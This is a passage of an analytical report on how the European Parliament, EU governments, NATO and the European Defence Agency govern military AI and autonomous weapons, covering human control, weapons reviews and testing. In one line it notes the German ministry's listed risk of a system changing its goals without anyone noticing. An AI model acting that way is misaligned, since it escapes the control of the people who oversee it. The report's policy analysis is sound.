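Systems that never receive EDF money do not go through this review. A consortium whose proposal the Commission rejected on ethical grounds could offer the same system to a national ministry. The Commission does not publish such rejections, so the ministry might not know that the proposal had been rejected.

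## The European Parliament's 2021 resolution and what came of it

The European Parliament helped write the ban on EU funding for certain autonomous weapons and has also asked for much broader rules on military AI. It set out its most detailed demands in a resolution of 20 January 2021, which passed by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. Gilles Lebreton, a French member from the far-right Identity and Democracy group, drafted the text for the committee and steered it to a vote as rapporteur.

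### What an own-initiative resolution can do

The Parliament usually amends and votes on laws that the Commission has proposed. In an own-initiative procedure, it picks the subject itself. A committee writes a report, and the full Parliament votes on it. The resulting resolution is not legally binding, because an EU law normally needs a Commission proposal and the Council's agreement, and the resolution has neither.

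The Parliament can make a stronger request than an ordinary resolution. Under Article 225 TFEU, a majority of all its members can formally request a proposal, and the Commission must give reasons if it refuses. The Parliament made such requests in October 2020 on the ethics of AI and on liability, but Parltrack lists Lebreton's report under the ordinary procedure. A formal request would have done little about weapons, since the treaties rule out legislation in foreign and security policy. In that field, Article 36 TEU only obliges the High Representative to ensure that the Parliament's views are "duly taken into consideration".

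A resolution can still matter later, if the Parliament insists on the same demands when it negotiates a law that needs its approval.

### What the Parliament asked for

The European Parliament's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2021), the Polish version of the adopted text, deals mainly with military uses in its first 50 paragraphs, then turns to public services such as courts and hospitals. Members wanted a common European legal framework with shared definitions and ethical principles, including for military AI. They pointed out that the Commission had ignored military uses in its 2020 white paper on AI. According to Silicon Republic, Lebreton meant the report to prepare the Commission's coming proposal for an AI law.

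Members also wanted a person to be able to correct, halt or disable an AI system at all times, for example if it behaved unexpectedly or an outsider interfered with it. This demand is much broader than the funding ban because it covers all civilian and military AI. It would apply to an agent that defends a network as well as to a drone.

On decision support, Members of the European Parliament warned against basing decisions solely on data, profiles and recommendations from machines. They proposed that an independent authority regularly audit high-risk AI, including systems that armed forces use.

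Parliament said that it must always be possible to identify the person who answers for a decision, and that states, parties to a conflict and individuals should be responsible even for a system's accidental effects. Holding individuals responsible for such effects would go well beyond existing criminal law, which mostly requires intent or knowledge.

Some of the drafting is careless. In paragraph 30, members required AI "in a military context" to tell combatants from civilians and to recognise when a soldier is surrendering, which makes sense for a weapon but not for software that orders spare parts.

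### "Last resort" or prohibition

The resolution is least clear about autonomous weapons. In paragraph 29, members insisted on an EU-wide strategy against them and a ban on "killer robots". In paragraph 34, they said that armies should use such weapons only as a last resort, and that the weapons are lawful only under strict human control, with a person able to take over at any time. Silicon Republic reported that members wanted to prohibit the weapons, but when the legal affairs committee approved the draft in December 2020, the European Parliament had announced that such weapons would be lawful only under human control.

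The confusion arises because members used "lethal autonomous weapons" in two senses. In paragraph 27 they defined them as weapons without meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets. Under that definition, such weapons can never meet the condition in paragraph 34. That paragraph makes sense only if the term also covers weapons that can attack by themselves but have a human supervisor.

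Several other paragraphs also make sense only with the broader meaning. Members wanted states to limit the use of autonomous weapons to defined cases, under authorisation procedures that the public or at least the national parliament can read. Such procedures would be unnecessary if the weapons were banned altogether. Members also wanted to add the weapons to the list in the Arms Trade Treaty and to forbid manufacturers from making them look human.

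The most sensible interpretation is that members wanted to ban weapons outside human control and restrict the rest. Paragraph 34 supports this because it ends with a ban, with no exceptions, on systems entirely outside human control and supervision. This would resemble the two-tier approach in the UN talks.

Paragraphs 27 and 34 still conflict in one respect. A drone might, for example, select a soldier and attack unless its operator intervenes within five seconds. Paragraph 34 would allow this as a last resort if the operator really could take over, but paragraph 27 would not, because it requires a human operator to decide whether to select a target and use lethal force.

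Members also left "last resort" unclear, since they did not specify which alternatives an army must try first. An army is most likely to run out of alternatives when the enemy is jamming its radio links or when too many targets arrive at once, which is also when a person is least able to take over.

Kakko (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*, warns that the last-resort argument affects which uses are allowed without any human control. The Parliament avoided the worst of this problem by requiring human control even when a weapon is used as a last resort. But if a person can control the weapon throughout, it is hard to see why an army should try every other weapon first.

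### The vote

The committee had approved the draft by 16 votes to 4. In the full Parliament, 53% of those who took part voted for it, compared with 82% for the *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which received 566 votes in favour, 47 against and 73 abstentions.

The totals do not show why 274 members voted against the 2021 text. Some may have objected to the last-resort wording. Parltrack lists a two-part vote on paragraph 34 and a separate vote on paragraph 37, which covers authorisation procedures. Political groups usually ask for such votes when they object to a passage or want to test support for it. Parliament adopted both paragraphs with the same content as in the committee's version, the European Parliament's *Rapport sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2021).

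The foreign affairs committee gave an opinion on the draft, and amendments proposed there show that some members wanted stricter rules while others worried about the disadvantages of having any. One amendment called on Russia and the United States to halt all design and production of lethal autonomous weapons. Another would have banned AI systems from automatically deciding to end a human life. But a third warned that authoritarian states would ignore the EU's approach and gain a military advantage, and a fourth would have made the member states the "deciding force" in any agreement.

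Weapons may not have been the main issue for many members, who were voting on facial recognition, social scoring and AI in the courts at the same time. The text may also have lost some support because of Lebreton's party, since many members are reluctant to back a report by the far right. By contrast, six groups from left to right had tabled the 2018 resolution together.

### From prohibition to capability

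The Parliament first called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2014, in a resolution on armed drones. In 2018 it repeated the call and asked for international negotiations on a binding treaty. It also stated that EU forces had no lethal autonomous weapons. If so, a ban would not have required European armies to give up any weapons they were using.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Parliament paid more attention to what European armies lacked. In its May 2022 resolution on AI in general, *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, it stressed that the EU was behind the United States and China. In March 2025 it adopted a resolution on the future of European defence, which was largely about spending, joint purchasing and industry. That October, after Russian incursions into European airspace, members backed shooting down drones that pose a threat,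 according to The Brussels Times' *EU countries should be allowed to shoot down drones*.

The January 2026 resolution on drones continued in this direction. Its rapporteur, Reinis Pozņaks, a Latvian member of the conservative ECR group, wanted Europe to be ready for "the battlefield of today, not the last war" (ECR Group's *SEDE backs ECR-led report on drones and modern warfare*). The European Parliament asked for anti-drone weapons in infantry units, joint training with Ukraine and AI-guided interception to make shooting down drones cheaper. It found the rules of engagement for drones unclear and wanted governments to review them so that forces could respond adequately to new threats, not to limit autonomy. *Drones e novos sistemas de guerra*, published by the trade site C-UAS Hub, says the report urges a shift away from a posture driven too much by regulation.

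The left-wing GUE/NGL group had co-sponsored the 2018 resolution, but its successor did not support the one on drones, as Unmanned Airspace's *European Parliament recommends major overhaul of the EU’s C-UAS capabilities* reports.

The Parliament's emphasis has moved from prohibition to capability, though less than it appears, since a resolution on drones will naturally deal more with equipment than one on autonomous weapons. In 2026 members still called for meaningful human control and asked governments to assess how drones affect ethical standards in warfare. Capability was already a concern in 2021, when members called for more investment in European defence AI, less dependence on foreign suppliers and common standards with allies.

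Readers can easily overlook the demands about human control in a long text about equipment. The European Commission's summary of the Parliament's requests, at the start of its reply to the drone resolution, does not mention human control.

### The call for a common position

In 2018 the Parliament wanted the EU to adopt a common position on lethal autonomous weapons before the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met that November. Such a position, now called a Council decision under Article 29 TEU, would have bound all member states.

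Federica Mogherini, then the High Representative, agreed that autonomous weapons must remain under human control, but her statements did not commit the governments to anything. *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that she intended to raise the subject with EU defence ministers and to keep consulting a panel of technology experts.

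The November deadline passed, and in January 2021 the Parliament was still asking the High Representative, the member states and the European Council to adopt a common position urgently (paragraphs 35 and 49 of the resolution).

The Council does not appear to have adopted one since. The governments have agreed on joint statements at the UN, but they disagreed over a treaty, which made a unanimous decision hard to reach.

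They might have agreed on a decision that required human control and left the question of a treaty open. It would have been weaker than what the Parliament wanted, but binding, unlike the joint statements.

### What happened to the other demands

The Commission answered the demand for a common legal framework within three months by proposing the AI Act in April 2021, but the proposal excluded systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The Commission formally replied to the resolution on 9 July, according to the European Parliament's file on the procedure. During negotiations on the Act, the Council wanted to widen the exclusion to defence and national security, and the final law excludes both.

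The Parliament had the most power to press its demand when the AI Act needed its approval. But its negotiating position of June 2023 kept the Commission's military exclusion, and in March 2024 it approved the final text by 523 votes to 46. It had a fair legal reason to drop the demand, since a single-market law offers little basis for regulating how armies fight.

The demand that people be able to halt a system became law for civilian AI through Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a person can intervene or stop them. There is no equivalent EU law for armed forces, only the questions about human control that applicants for European Defence Fund grants must answer.

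The funding ban is the only demand about autonomous weapons that became binding EU law. The resolution did not cause it, because the Parliament and the Council had already agreed on it before members voted in January 2021. Paragraph 41 welcomes the agreement but overstates the ban's scope by leaving out the words that limit it to strikes against humans. The Greens/EFA's *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots* (2018) had listed three aims for the earlier resolution: a common position, a ban treaty and no EDF money for killer robots. Only the third has been even partly achieved.

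The Parliament proposed making individuals answer for the accidental effects of military AI. EU governments affirm human responsibility at the UN, but no EU law has put that proposal into effect.

The proposal for independent audits made no progress, and no EU authority inspects the AI systems that armed forces use. EU law also does not require governments to publish the procedures they would use to authorise an autonomous weapon.

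The Parliament also wanted the EU's common rules on arms exports to cover weapons that use AI. They largely do already, because they apply to everything on the EU's list of military goods, including armed drones and specially designed military software. But a drone needs an export licence because it is a military drone, and the criteria for granting one do not specifically include whether the buyer can control the drone. The Arms Trade Treaty similarly covers combat aircraft and missiles, some of which may be autonomous, but has no separate category for autonomous weapons.

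The demands for investment and independence from foreign suppliers made the most progress, through the EDF and the newer defence programmes. One of these programmes, EDIP, now caps components from outside the EU and its associated countries at 35%, according to the European Commission.

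## National doctrines on military AI

The European Parliament can ask for limits on military AI, but national governments decide which systems their armies buy, who operates them and what orders the operators follow. Humanitarian law still binds member states despite the AI Act's military exclusion, so Torregrosa Basco overstates the exclusion's effect in concluding that it gives them complete freedom to develop, buy and use such systems. But no EU institution can stop a government from fielding a system it has paid for itself, so the practical limits depend mostly on the instructions each government gives its forces.

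EU governments set out their positions on military AI in very different kinds of text. France relies on an ethics committee's opinions and a ministerial instruction, Germany on a long administrative concept document, and the Netherlands on letters to parliament. Italy's AI law exempts defence, and Austria has put most of its effort into a treaty.

### France: autonomy under command

French policy rests on a distinction between fully autonomous lethal weapons (SALA, in the French abbreviation) and lethal weapons with some autonomous functions (SALIA). The distinction comes from the *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie des systèmes d'armes létaux*, a 2021 opinion by the Comité d'éthique de la défense, which advises the armed forces minister on ethics. The committee rejected SALA but accepted SALIA, even with decision-making functions, provided that human commanders keep their role.

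The committee objected that SALA would break the chain of command, conflict with the constitutional principle that the state must be free to decide how to use its armed forces, offer no assurance of compliance with humanitarian law, and violate the military ethics of French soldiers, which include honour and restraint. The first two objections concern command rather than civilians, which helps to explain where the committee drew the line. It seems to have worried more about losing command of a weapon than about letting a weapon select targets.

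The ministry took a similar view. According to the trade site ActuIA, it condemned any wish to develop, use or export fully autonomous weapons, which it described as able to change their rules for using lethal force beyond the original limits. Most autonomous weapons cannot do that. For example, a munition that searches a fixed area for half an hour and attacks any tank it recognises chooses its own target but cannot rewrite its instructions. It would probably count as a SALIA, and France could use it if a commander had set the area, the time and the type of target.

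France has therefore given up little so far by rejecting lethal autonomous weapons systems (SALA), since officers have little use for a weapon that may change its orders on the way to the target. A 2020 report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, found that no such weapons existed and that they were of no operational interest to the armed forces.

The committee later extended its advice to all military AI in its *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, which contains nine principles and twelve recommendations. The committee did not set a minimum level of human control. It said the level should depend on the context, such as how hostile the environment is, and on the commander's assessment of the situation. It wanted commanders to be able to turn a system's automation up or down, and to report their decisions to their superiors.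 For example, a commander might let a vehicle's gun fire by itself at incoming drones, then switch it back to manual when refugees approach, provided the commander notices them in time.

The committee also recommended training soldiers to recognise when an AI function has degraded, to take over from it and to fight without it. It opposed banning any line of research in advance, arguing that France needs to know what an enemy might use, even if French forces could not use it themselves.

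The ministry checks the legality of new weapons during preparation and development, and can check them again in service. The committee says a weapon needs a new check when new technology or a change of doctrine alters its functions enough to cast doubt on the earlier opinion. This should cover major software updates, a subject the UN experts dropped from their 2026 report.

Since May 2024 a single agency, AMIAD, has led the ministry's work on AI. According to a description republished by AASSDN, an association of former intelligence staff, the agency reports directly to the minister, and its main task is turning experiments into systems the forces can use. AMIAD has presented DeMAIA, a system that analyses images from six cameras on a Griffon armoured vehicle and draws a red rectangle around people or equipment up to three kilometres away. Thierry reports that the armed forces are also working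 on Arcadia, a command-and-control system. AMIAD builds systems and does not regulate them, so independent checks have to come from elsewhere.

France's most detailed limits on military AI are in the ethics committee's opinions, which are public but only advisory. The text that binds the whole ministry is a January 2024 instruction in which the minister set out a strategy to speed up the use of defence AI.

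Members of parliament can question those responsible, as the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale did with AMIAD's director in January 2025, but they know less about the spending. The military budget law for 2024 to 2030 provides €2 billion for defence AI. According to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, this covers everything from intelligence to predictive maintenance, with no explicit earmarks. The total therefore does not show how much France spends on software that recommends targets. The amendment proposed reserving €500 million for AI that supports command.

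### Germany: control without interaction

Germany has published a much more detailed policy. The defence ministry (BMVg) put its concept *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) into force on 9 April for itself and the armed forces. It covers everything from personnel management to weapons.

The ministry agreed with the foreign ministry to define a lethal autonomous weapon as one whose main purpose is to use lethal force exclusively against people. The weapon must also perceive its surroundings, assess the situation, decide, act and learn from the result, all without any human influence or control. This definition excludes a drone that targets tanks, as well as one that attacks soldiers but does not learn. The ministry complains that public debate often wrongly equates the armed forces' use of AI with lethal autonomous weapons, but its definition is so narrow that almost nothing an army might want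 to buy would meet it.

Germany takes part in international efforts to regulate or outlaw these weapons, but a ban with such a narrow scope would achieve little. The ministry's conditions for other weapons with autonomous functions matter more. The people responsible must have suitable training, understand how the weapon works and reacts to its surroundings, and be able to monitor its reliability. They must set the mission's aim, target types, duration and area. They must also test the weapon, review its legality, take responsibility for its use and keep it within a human chain of command. Germany and France promote these conditions together in the UN talks.

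None of them requires a person to approve each attack. The German ministry states that human control is not the same as human interaction. It says people should take part in selecting and attacking targets "whenever possible", but not every use of a weapon requires it. Less interaction may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city.

This position is defensible because a well-tested weapon that can search only a small area for ten minutes may be under better control than one whose exhausted operator approves every target. But it makes the limits on each mission very important, and "whenever possible" is vague. It could mean whenever the radio link works, or whenever the army can wait for a person without losing an advantage.

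Before any AI system goes into service, the ministry requires a conformity check against the law, ethical norms and NATO's principles, followed by an approval for use. A substantial change to the system requires a new check. Weapons also need a separate legal review. Specialists who were not directly involved in developing the system must validate it, and again whenever engineers retrain it.

High-risk systems must pass "zero-failure tests", in which they may not make a single mistake. The public version does not specify how many cases a test must contain. A system that makes no mistakes in 100 independent cases could still have an error rate of about 3%, which would be worrying for software that has to recognise ambulances.

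The ministry also wants to update AI systems during missions, after validating the new version, and to adapt weapons frequently to battlefield conditions. This could put validators under pressure to work quickly. If an enemy has found a way to fool a drone's software, the unit flying it will want the corrected version within days.

The ministry generally aims to enable responsible use of AI without substantially restricting or delaying it. It treats bans as a last resort and wants planners to consider the risks of not using AI as well as those of using it. The risks it lists include users trusting a system too much, staff losing skills through constant reliance on AI, and a system changing its goals without anyone noticing.

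One passage on ethics is more worrying. The ministry wants to consider how values change in crises and conflicts and, if necessary, adapt its ethical principles in line with international law. A country under attack will probably accept risks it would reject in peacetime. But if the principles relax when a war starts, they will restrain an army less during the period when it uses its weapons most.

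The ministry takes a stricter view of the AI Act than might be expected of a defence ministry. In a legal opinion of January 2025, it accepted that a system's purpose, not its user, decides whether the Act's exemption applies. Project teams should normally determine and document that purpose during the initial analysis. France's ethics committee, by contrast, warned that applying civilian rules to personnel, finance and logistics software could hinder military operations.

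In 2026 the German government told the Bundestag that its new post of Chief AI Officer was a counterpart to AMIAD. That comparison is generous, because AMIAD develops systems, while the Chief AI Officer coordinates policy and chairs a council that leaves existing responsibilities unchanged.

The concept governs the ministry and the armed forces internally, but it is not a law, and outsiders probably could not rely on it in court. As of April, the ministry still had to write its detailed rules on risk management and a checklist for regular audits. The public version is "largely" based on a classified one, and readers cannot tell what the ministry removed. The ministry also published only part of its first military strategy, as BMVg's *Gesamtkonzeption militärische Verteidigung* (2026).

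### The Netherlands: open reviews and an undefined standard

Much of Dutch policy appears in letters to parliament. In one, the ministers of foreign affairs and defence accepted the advice of two expert councils to seek an international ban on fully autonomous weapons (Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie, 2022). They considered partly autonomous weapons necessary for a properly equipped army, in part because people react too slowly to stop hypersonic missiles.

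The ministers recognised that the effect of a ban would depend on how it defined autonomous weapons. A broad ban might cover the Goalkeeper, a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, and the Patriot air-defence system, both of which they considered important for national security. A narrow ban might have little practical effect, and this applies to a ban based on the German definition. Like the French committee, the ministers wanted to remain free to study fully autonomous weapons that an enemy might use.

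They accepted meaningful human control, which they understood as preserving human judgement when forces use a weapon, as the basis for regulating partly autonomous weapons. They declined to define it specifically because the control needed against a missile over the open sea differs from that needed in a crowded city. They regarded the type of target, the duration, the area and the design of the controls as good starting points. This flexibility is sensible for commanders, but it leaves engineers with no specific definition to test a system against. The ministry could have defined the term separately for a few common situations.

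The Netherlands is unusually open about its weapons reviews. A committee, the AIRCW, examines new weapons and methods of warfare, and the defence minister decides, based on its advice, whether the armed forces may use them. The committee publishes its advice online, leaving out commercial and operational secrets, so outsiders can see some of the legal reasoning. Dutch ministers opposed making full publication compulsory for every country.

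The Dutch government also answers parliament fairly quickly. When two members of the lower house asked about military AI in April 2026, it replied 27 days later (Tweede Kamer, 2026), while the European Commission took far longer to answer the question about its ethics reviews. The government said it endorsed NATO's principles for AI and was working on a process for buying AI responsibly, but it was still studying how to verify and validate military AI for safe use.

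By then, the Netherlands had been promoting responsible military AI abroad for three years, since it hosted the first REAIM summit. The Ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken (2025) reported that it had also presented a blueprint at a conference in March 2025 to help defence organisations put a responsible AI policy into practice. The government evidently found it easier to agree on what such a policy should contain than to work out how to test a system. Testing is a hard technical problem everywhere, however, and the government did promise technical measures, such as simulations, to validate models before operational use.

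In the Ministerie van Defensie's letter *Tweesporenbeleid ‘AI-Decision Support System’* (2026), the state secretary for defence explained that the Dutch forces would keep using decision-support software from the American company Palantir until a European system could replace it. The basic version of that system should be ready in mid-2028. Until then, only Palantir employees with Dutch nationality and security screening may access the network, and all data stay in the ministry's private cloud in the Netherlands. Palantir's staff take no part in operations or exercises and can see only metadata, such as usage statistics.

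These three safeguards protect Dutch data and independence from the supplier. They do not address whether the software's recommendations are right, or whether officers have the time and information to question them. The Ministerie van Defensie may have other rules for that, but it mentioned none when it explained to parliament how it would use Palantir "responsibly". The ministry also published the internal note behind the decision, which lists the same three.

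The letters are political commitments rather than laws. The Dutch parliament can hold ministers to them with questions and motions, but a new government can change course, and there is some pressure to do so. In a parliamentary debate, the centre-right VVD praised the focus on human control but warned against naivety, pointing to the use of AI by both sides in Ukraine.

### Italy and Austria: a law and a campaign

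Italy is unusual in having a general national law on AI, Law 132 of 2025, but the law exempts the armed forces' national defence activities. These activities must still respect the fundamental rights and freedoms in the constitution. That requirement may matter for domestic surveillance but gives little guidance on when a drone may attack. The law does not ban any weapon, define human control over the use of force, or require the government to publish anything about its weapons reviews, so it can constrain the armed forces less than an administrative concept does.

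Austria has gone furthest in diplomacy. CMS lists it among the countries calling for strict limits on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control. In 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty to guarantee such control over the weapons' critical functions, and in April 2024 Austria hosted an international conference in Vienna to build support for one.

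This campaign is foreign policy and does not by itself determine which systems Austrian officers use. Austria's position in the UN talks also does not show how it reviews new weapons. Austria could set stricter rules for its own forces without waiting for a treaty. It did something similar in 1999, when it banned nuclear weapons from its territory by constitutional law. A national ban on some autonomous weapons would change little on the battlefield, since Austria is a small, neutral country, but it would force the government to write a workable definition, which could be useful in negotiations.

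### How the five compare

There appears to be no reliable count of how many of the 27 member states have published a policy on military AI. Beyond the countries described above, Poland and Spain also have defence AI strategies. Any count would depend on whether it included UN statements, procurement plans and partly classified documents. A count based only on general national AI strategies would have left out Germany for years, because its 2018 and 2020 strategies did not deal with defence.

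| State | What it rejects | How it understands human control | Who checks a system before use | What outsiders can see | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Weapons that can change their own rules for lethal force | Depends on context and the commander's judgement | The ministry reviews legality, and again if functions change enough | Ethics opinions, some hearings, total budget | Opinions are advisory; the 2024 instruction binds the ministry |
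| Germany | Weapons outside a human chain of command; very narrow definition of lethal autonomous weapons | Training, testing and mission limits; no approval of each attack required | The ministry checks conformity, approves use and reviews weapons separately | Public version of a classified concept | Internal rules for the ministry and forces |
| Netherlands | Fully autonomous weapons, through an international ban | Human judgement, with no fixed definition | The AIRCW advises and the minister decides | Edited reviews, letters and answers to parliament | Political commitments |
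| Italy | Nothing specific in its AI law | Not defined in its AI law | The state must review new weapons; the AI law adds no check | The law itself | Binding law, but it exempts defence |
| Austria | Weapons without meaningful human control, through a treaty | Human control over a weapon's critical functions | The state must review new weapons | Diplomatic positions | Foreign policy |

### What happens when forces operate together

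Although their definitions differ, France, Germany and the Netherlands all accept weapons that choose their own targets in some circumstances, and all let the necessary level of control vary with the situation. In a joint operation, however, officers from different countries may disagree about how much control a situation requires.

Dutch army brigades already serve in German divisions. A German commander might want to send munitions to search a wood for enemy vehicles for half an hour, and ask a Dutch unit for the coordinates. Germany may have approved the munition for this use in its review, but the Netherlands may have approved it only for ten minutes over open ground, or never reviewed it. The Dutch officers would then have to ask their government whether they could help.

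Coalitions usually deal with such differences through caveats, restrictions that a government places on what its forces may do under foreign command. Commanders can plan around a caveat if they know about it in advance. This is harder with software, because an update may invalidate one country's approval but not another's. If Germany updates a munition during a mission and considers the change minor, its Dutch partners might think it requires a new review. The simplest remedy would be for governments to share test results and agree on which changes require new tests.

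Decision-support systems create a less visible problem. One country's software may recommend a target to another country's gunner, who has to verify it but may not have access to the original images or the software's error rates. Governments have reasons to withhold this information. The Netherlands wants full control of its data. In France, the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, has designated defence AI an essential security interest, according to a ministry text republished by AASSDN. Article 346 TFEU uses almost the same phrase in allowing governments to withhold information. The French ethics committee wanted national control over data, while preserving the ability to work with allies as far as possible.

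A common system would make it easier to trace such recommendations. The Dutch ministry is discussing joint development with Germany, France, Norway and the United Kingdom. But shared software could spread the same mistake to several armies at once, so it would need stricter testing than a national system. Germany wants common standards in NATO and the EU, and intends to add national requirements only when legally or politically unavoidable. That should help its forces work with others, but it also means Germany will seldom demand more than its allies can agree on.

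The widest gap in doctrine may be between Europe and the United States. ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, notes that Europeans had assumed the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would comply with principles the allies shared. Under the second Trump administration, US policy has prioritized speed and set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. European armies have also adopted AI at different rates, so some depend on American technology more than others.

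In 2026, Dutch members of parliament asked what the government would do if the AI in an American programme for drones that fly alongside fighter jets did not meet Dutch or European standards. According to the Tweede Kamer's record, the government answered that the programme used an open architecture, so the Netherlands could still develop software to its own standards with European partners. That would solve the problem for Dutch drones, but Dutch pilots could still fly alongside American drones that did not meet those standards.

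## NATO's principles and the European Defence Agency's guidance

Armies that fight together need some shared idea of what makes an AI system safe enough to use. In Europe, most shared guidance comes from NATO and the European Defence Agency. NATO has six principles and a board to help put them into practice, and the agency has published a long technical white paper. National armies can ignore the details of both, though NATO governments have promised to follow the principles.

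### The six principles

NATO allies committed to six Principles of Responsible Use in the AI strategy they adopted in October 2021. The principles apply to every type of military AI throughout its life cycle and do not change existing legal duties.

| Principle | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Developers and users follow national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where they apply | How to settle differences between allies' laws |
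| Responsibility and accountability | People use appropriate judgement and care, and human responsibility is clear | Whether the developer, the buyer or the commander answers for a failure |
| Explainability and traceability | The system is appropriately understandable, and NATO or national procedures exist to verify and validate it | How much an operator has to understand |
| Reliability | The system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testers check its safety, security and robustness in those uses throughout its life | What failure rate is acceptable |
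| Governability | The system does what its developers intended, allows appropriate interaction with people, and makes it possible to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate it | How quickly, and who or what intervenes |
| Bias mitigation | Developers and users take active steps to minimise unintended bias in systems and data | How much bias is tolerable |

Three of the six principles depend on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". Some flexibility is unavoidable because the text covers both missile defence and spare parts, and governments with different doctrines all had to accept it. But this flexibility means that an ally can rarely show that another has broken a principle.

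The principles do not ban any weapon or require meaningful human control over the choice of targets. An autonomous munition could comply with all six if it was lawful, well tested and easy to call off. Unlike the European Defence Fund's ban, however, the governability principle also covers software that does not carry out attacks.

Reliability is the most concrete principle, and the hardest to apply to general-purpose AI models, because staff can use the same language model to summarise a weather report and to rank targets. To comply, an army would have to decide which uses it allows, test the model for each one and stop its staff from using it for anything else.

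### The 2024 revision

When NATO revised the strategy in 2024, it kept the six principles and called for the use of generative AI "as soon as possible" where applicable. It also raised several new questions, including who is accountable when people and machines work as a team and what happens when armies use products designed for civilians. It described the safety concerns as significant, particularly for military use, but did not add a principle for them.

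The revised goals are firmer on adopting AI than on adopting it responsibly. Allies are to take "measurable steps" to integrate AI through commitments in NATO's defence planning process, in which the alliance agrees what forces and equipment each country should provide. For responsible use, NATO wants a "growing range" of standards, assessment templates and review processes, but sets no number or deadline. A defence ministry may therefore find it easier to show that it has adopted AI than that it has done so responsibly.

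The most useful addition is a plan to enable laboratories and test centres across the alliance to determine whether an application is safe and complies with NATO's principles. Many of these centres already belong to the network of DIANA, NATO's programme for defence start-ups. They will need to agree on what compliance means before they can give consistent answers.

### How a principle reaches a project

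NATO set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022. Each ally nominates one member, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. According to NATO's *Summary of the establishment of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board* (2022), the board produces toolkits and guides their use, while NATO's AI project leaders periodically assess their own compliance with NATO's AI principles. The board must also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid adoption of AI.

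Self-assessment requires few resources, and project leaders know their systems best. But they also have a reason to rate those systems generously, since a bad result could delay their project. The founding summary does not give the board the power to stop a project or to inspect one without being asked.

A certification standard could make these assessments more consistent. In February 2023 the board started work on one for companies and institutions throughout the alliance. NATO (2023) expected to finish it by the end of that year and said it would include quality controls and turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", particularly for governability, traceability and reliability.

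NATO does not appear to have published the standard. The public summary of the 2024 strategy does not mention it, and the European Defence Agency's account of the board a year later describes the toolkits but no finished standard. NATO may have issued it internally, but a supplier or a member of a national parliament cannot look up what it requires.

NATO did disclose that this would be a process standard, which sets out how a team should work rather than how well the product must perform. For example, it might require a team to write a test plan, record the results and have someone review them. A team could do all of that and still field software that misses one vehicle in five, unless the standard also required the team to set a maximum error rate and stay within it.

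NATO has since published more measurable criteria, but only for data. Its data quality framework, released in August 2025 and aligned with its AI principles, has indicators for accuracy, completeness, timeliness and four other qualities (NATO, 2025). Good data helps make software reliable, but the indicators do not measure whether an operator can stop a system.

NATO applies stricter rules to its own AI systems than to those of its members. Its commands and agencies must comply with the certification standard "once issued", and NATO has also promised to carry out risk or impact assessments before it deploys AI. These rules apply to the surveillance drones NATO owns and the targeting support system it has bought. Allies, by contrast, "may choose" to use the board's toolkits for their own systems. Since members own nearly all the alliance's weapons, the stricter rules apply to only a small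 part of its military AI.

Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta are in the EU but not in NATO, so they have not made even the general promise to follow NATO's principles. They can still adopt the principles for their own forces. All four also take part in the European Defence Agency, whose guidance borrows from NATO.

### The agency's white paper

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is a "food for thought" paper for defence ministries and industry and creates no obligations for member states. EU defence ministries approved it in December 2024. A volunteer group wrote it. Of the 16 listed authors, ten worked for companies, including Airbus, Thales and the missile maker MBDA, and only three worked for defence ministries. The paper benefits from the experience of people who build these systems, but their employers would have to meet any standard based on it.

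The agency recommends that a ministry assess the technical risks of a system before the critical design review, when buyer and supplier settle the detailed design. The ministry can still change the design then without rebuilding the product. Each risk should have a countermeasure and a way to measure whether it works. If the risk is that software will miss vehicles in fog, for instance, the countermeasure might be an infrared camera, and the measure would be the share of vehicles the software finds in fog. Testers repeat the measurement during acceptance trials, and the buyer then decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

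The paper also calls for engineers to test an AI model first on the large computers where they develop it, and then on the hardware that will run it. The second test matters because engineers often have to compress a model to fit a drone's small processor, which can change its results. Simulations, field trials and a final validation follow.

Civil aviation regulators can rely on fairly stable conditions, but in war the enemy deliberately changes them. In an example from the European Defence Agency, soldiers cover anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation overnight, and the software on a fighter aircraft no longer recognises the batteries. Engineers then have to retrain the software before the next mission, which leaves no time to repeat the whole approval process. The agency says new approaches "need to be invented", and that they must balance the safety of the system and its users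 against the mission and the aims of the war. This balance leaves out civilians, who would be in danger if the retrained software mistook a farm vehicle for a missile launcher.

Because nobody can test every situation in advance, the agency expects armies to depend more on runtime assurance, or checks that run while a system is in use. For example, a separate monitor might detect unusual behaviour in a drone and switch it to a simpler backup system. This could catch some of the errors that a rushed update introduces, but only those that produce signs the monitor's designers anticipated.

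The agency's paper is much more specific than NATO's principles about the people who use AI. Its 18 human factors requirements include displays that make clear who is in control and enough training for operators to keep their skills. Designers should also model what happens when operators are tired or bored, or lose the radio link. The agency warns against relying on a person as the only safeguard when technology fails, and questions whether faster decisions are necessarily better. However, it does not specify how often operators should train or how many systems one person can supervise.

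### Civilian standards and lists of values

The European Defence Agency takes its definition of AI from the AI Act and its seven ethical requirements from an EU expert group on civilian AI. It also relies heavily on standards from civilian bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and on work by the EU's aviation safety agency. Using civilian standards should save money, since many suppliers already follow them and would otherwise have to follow two sets of rules.

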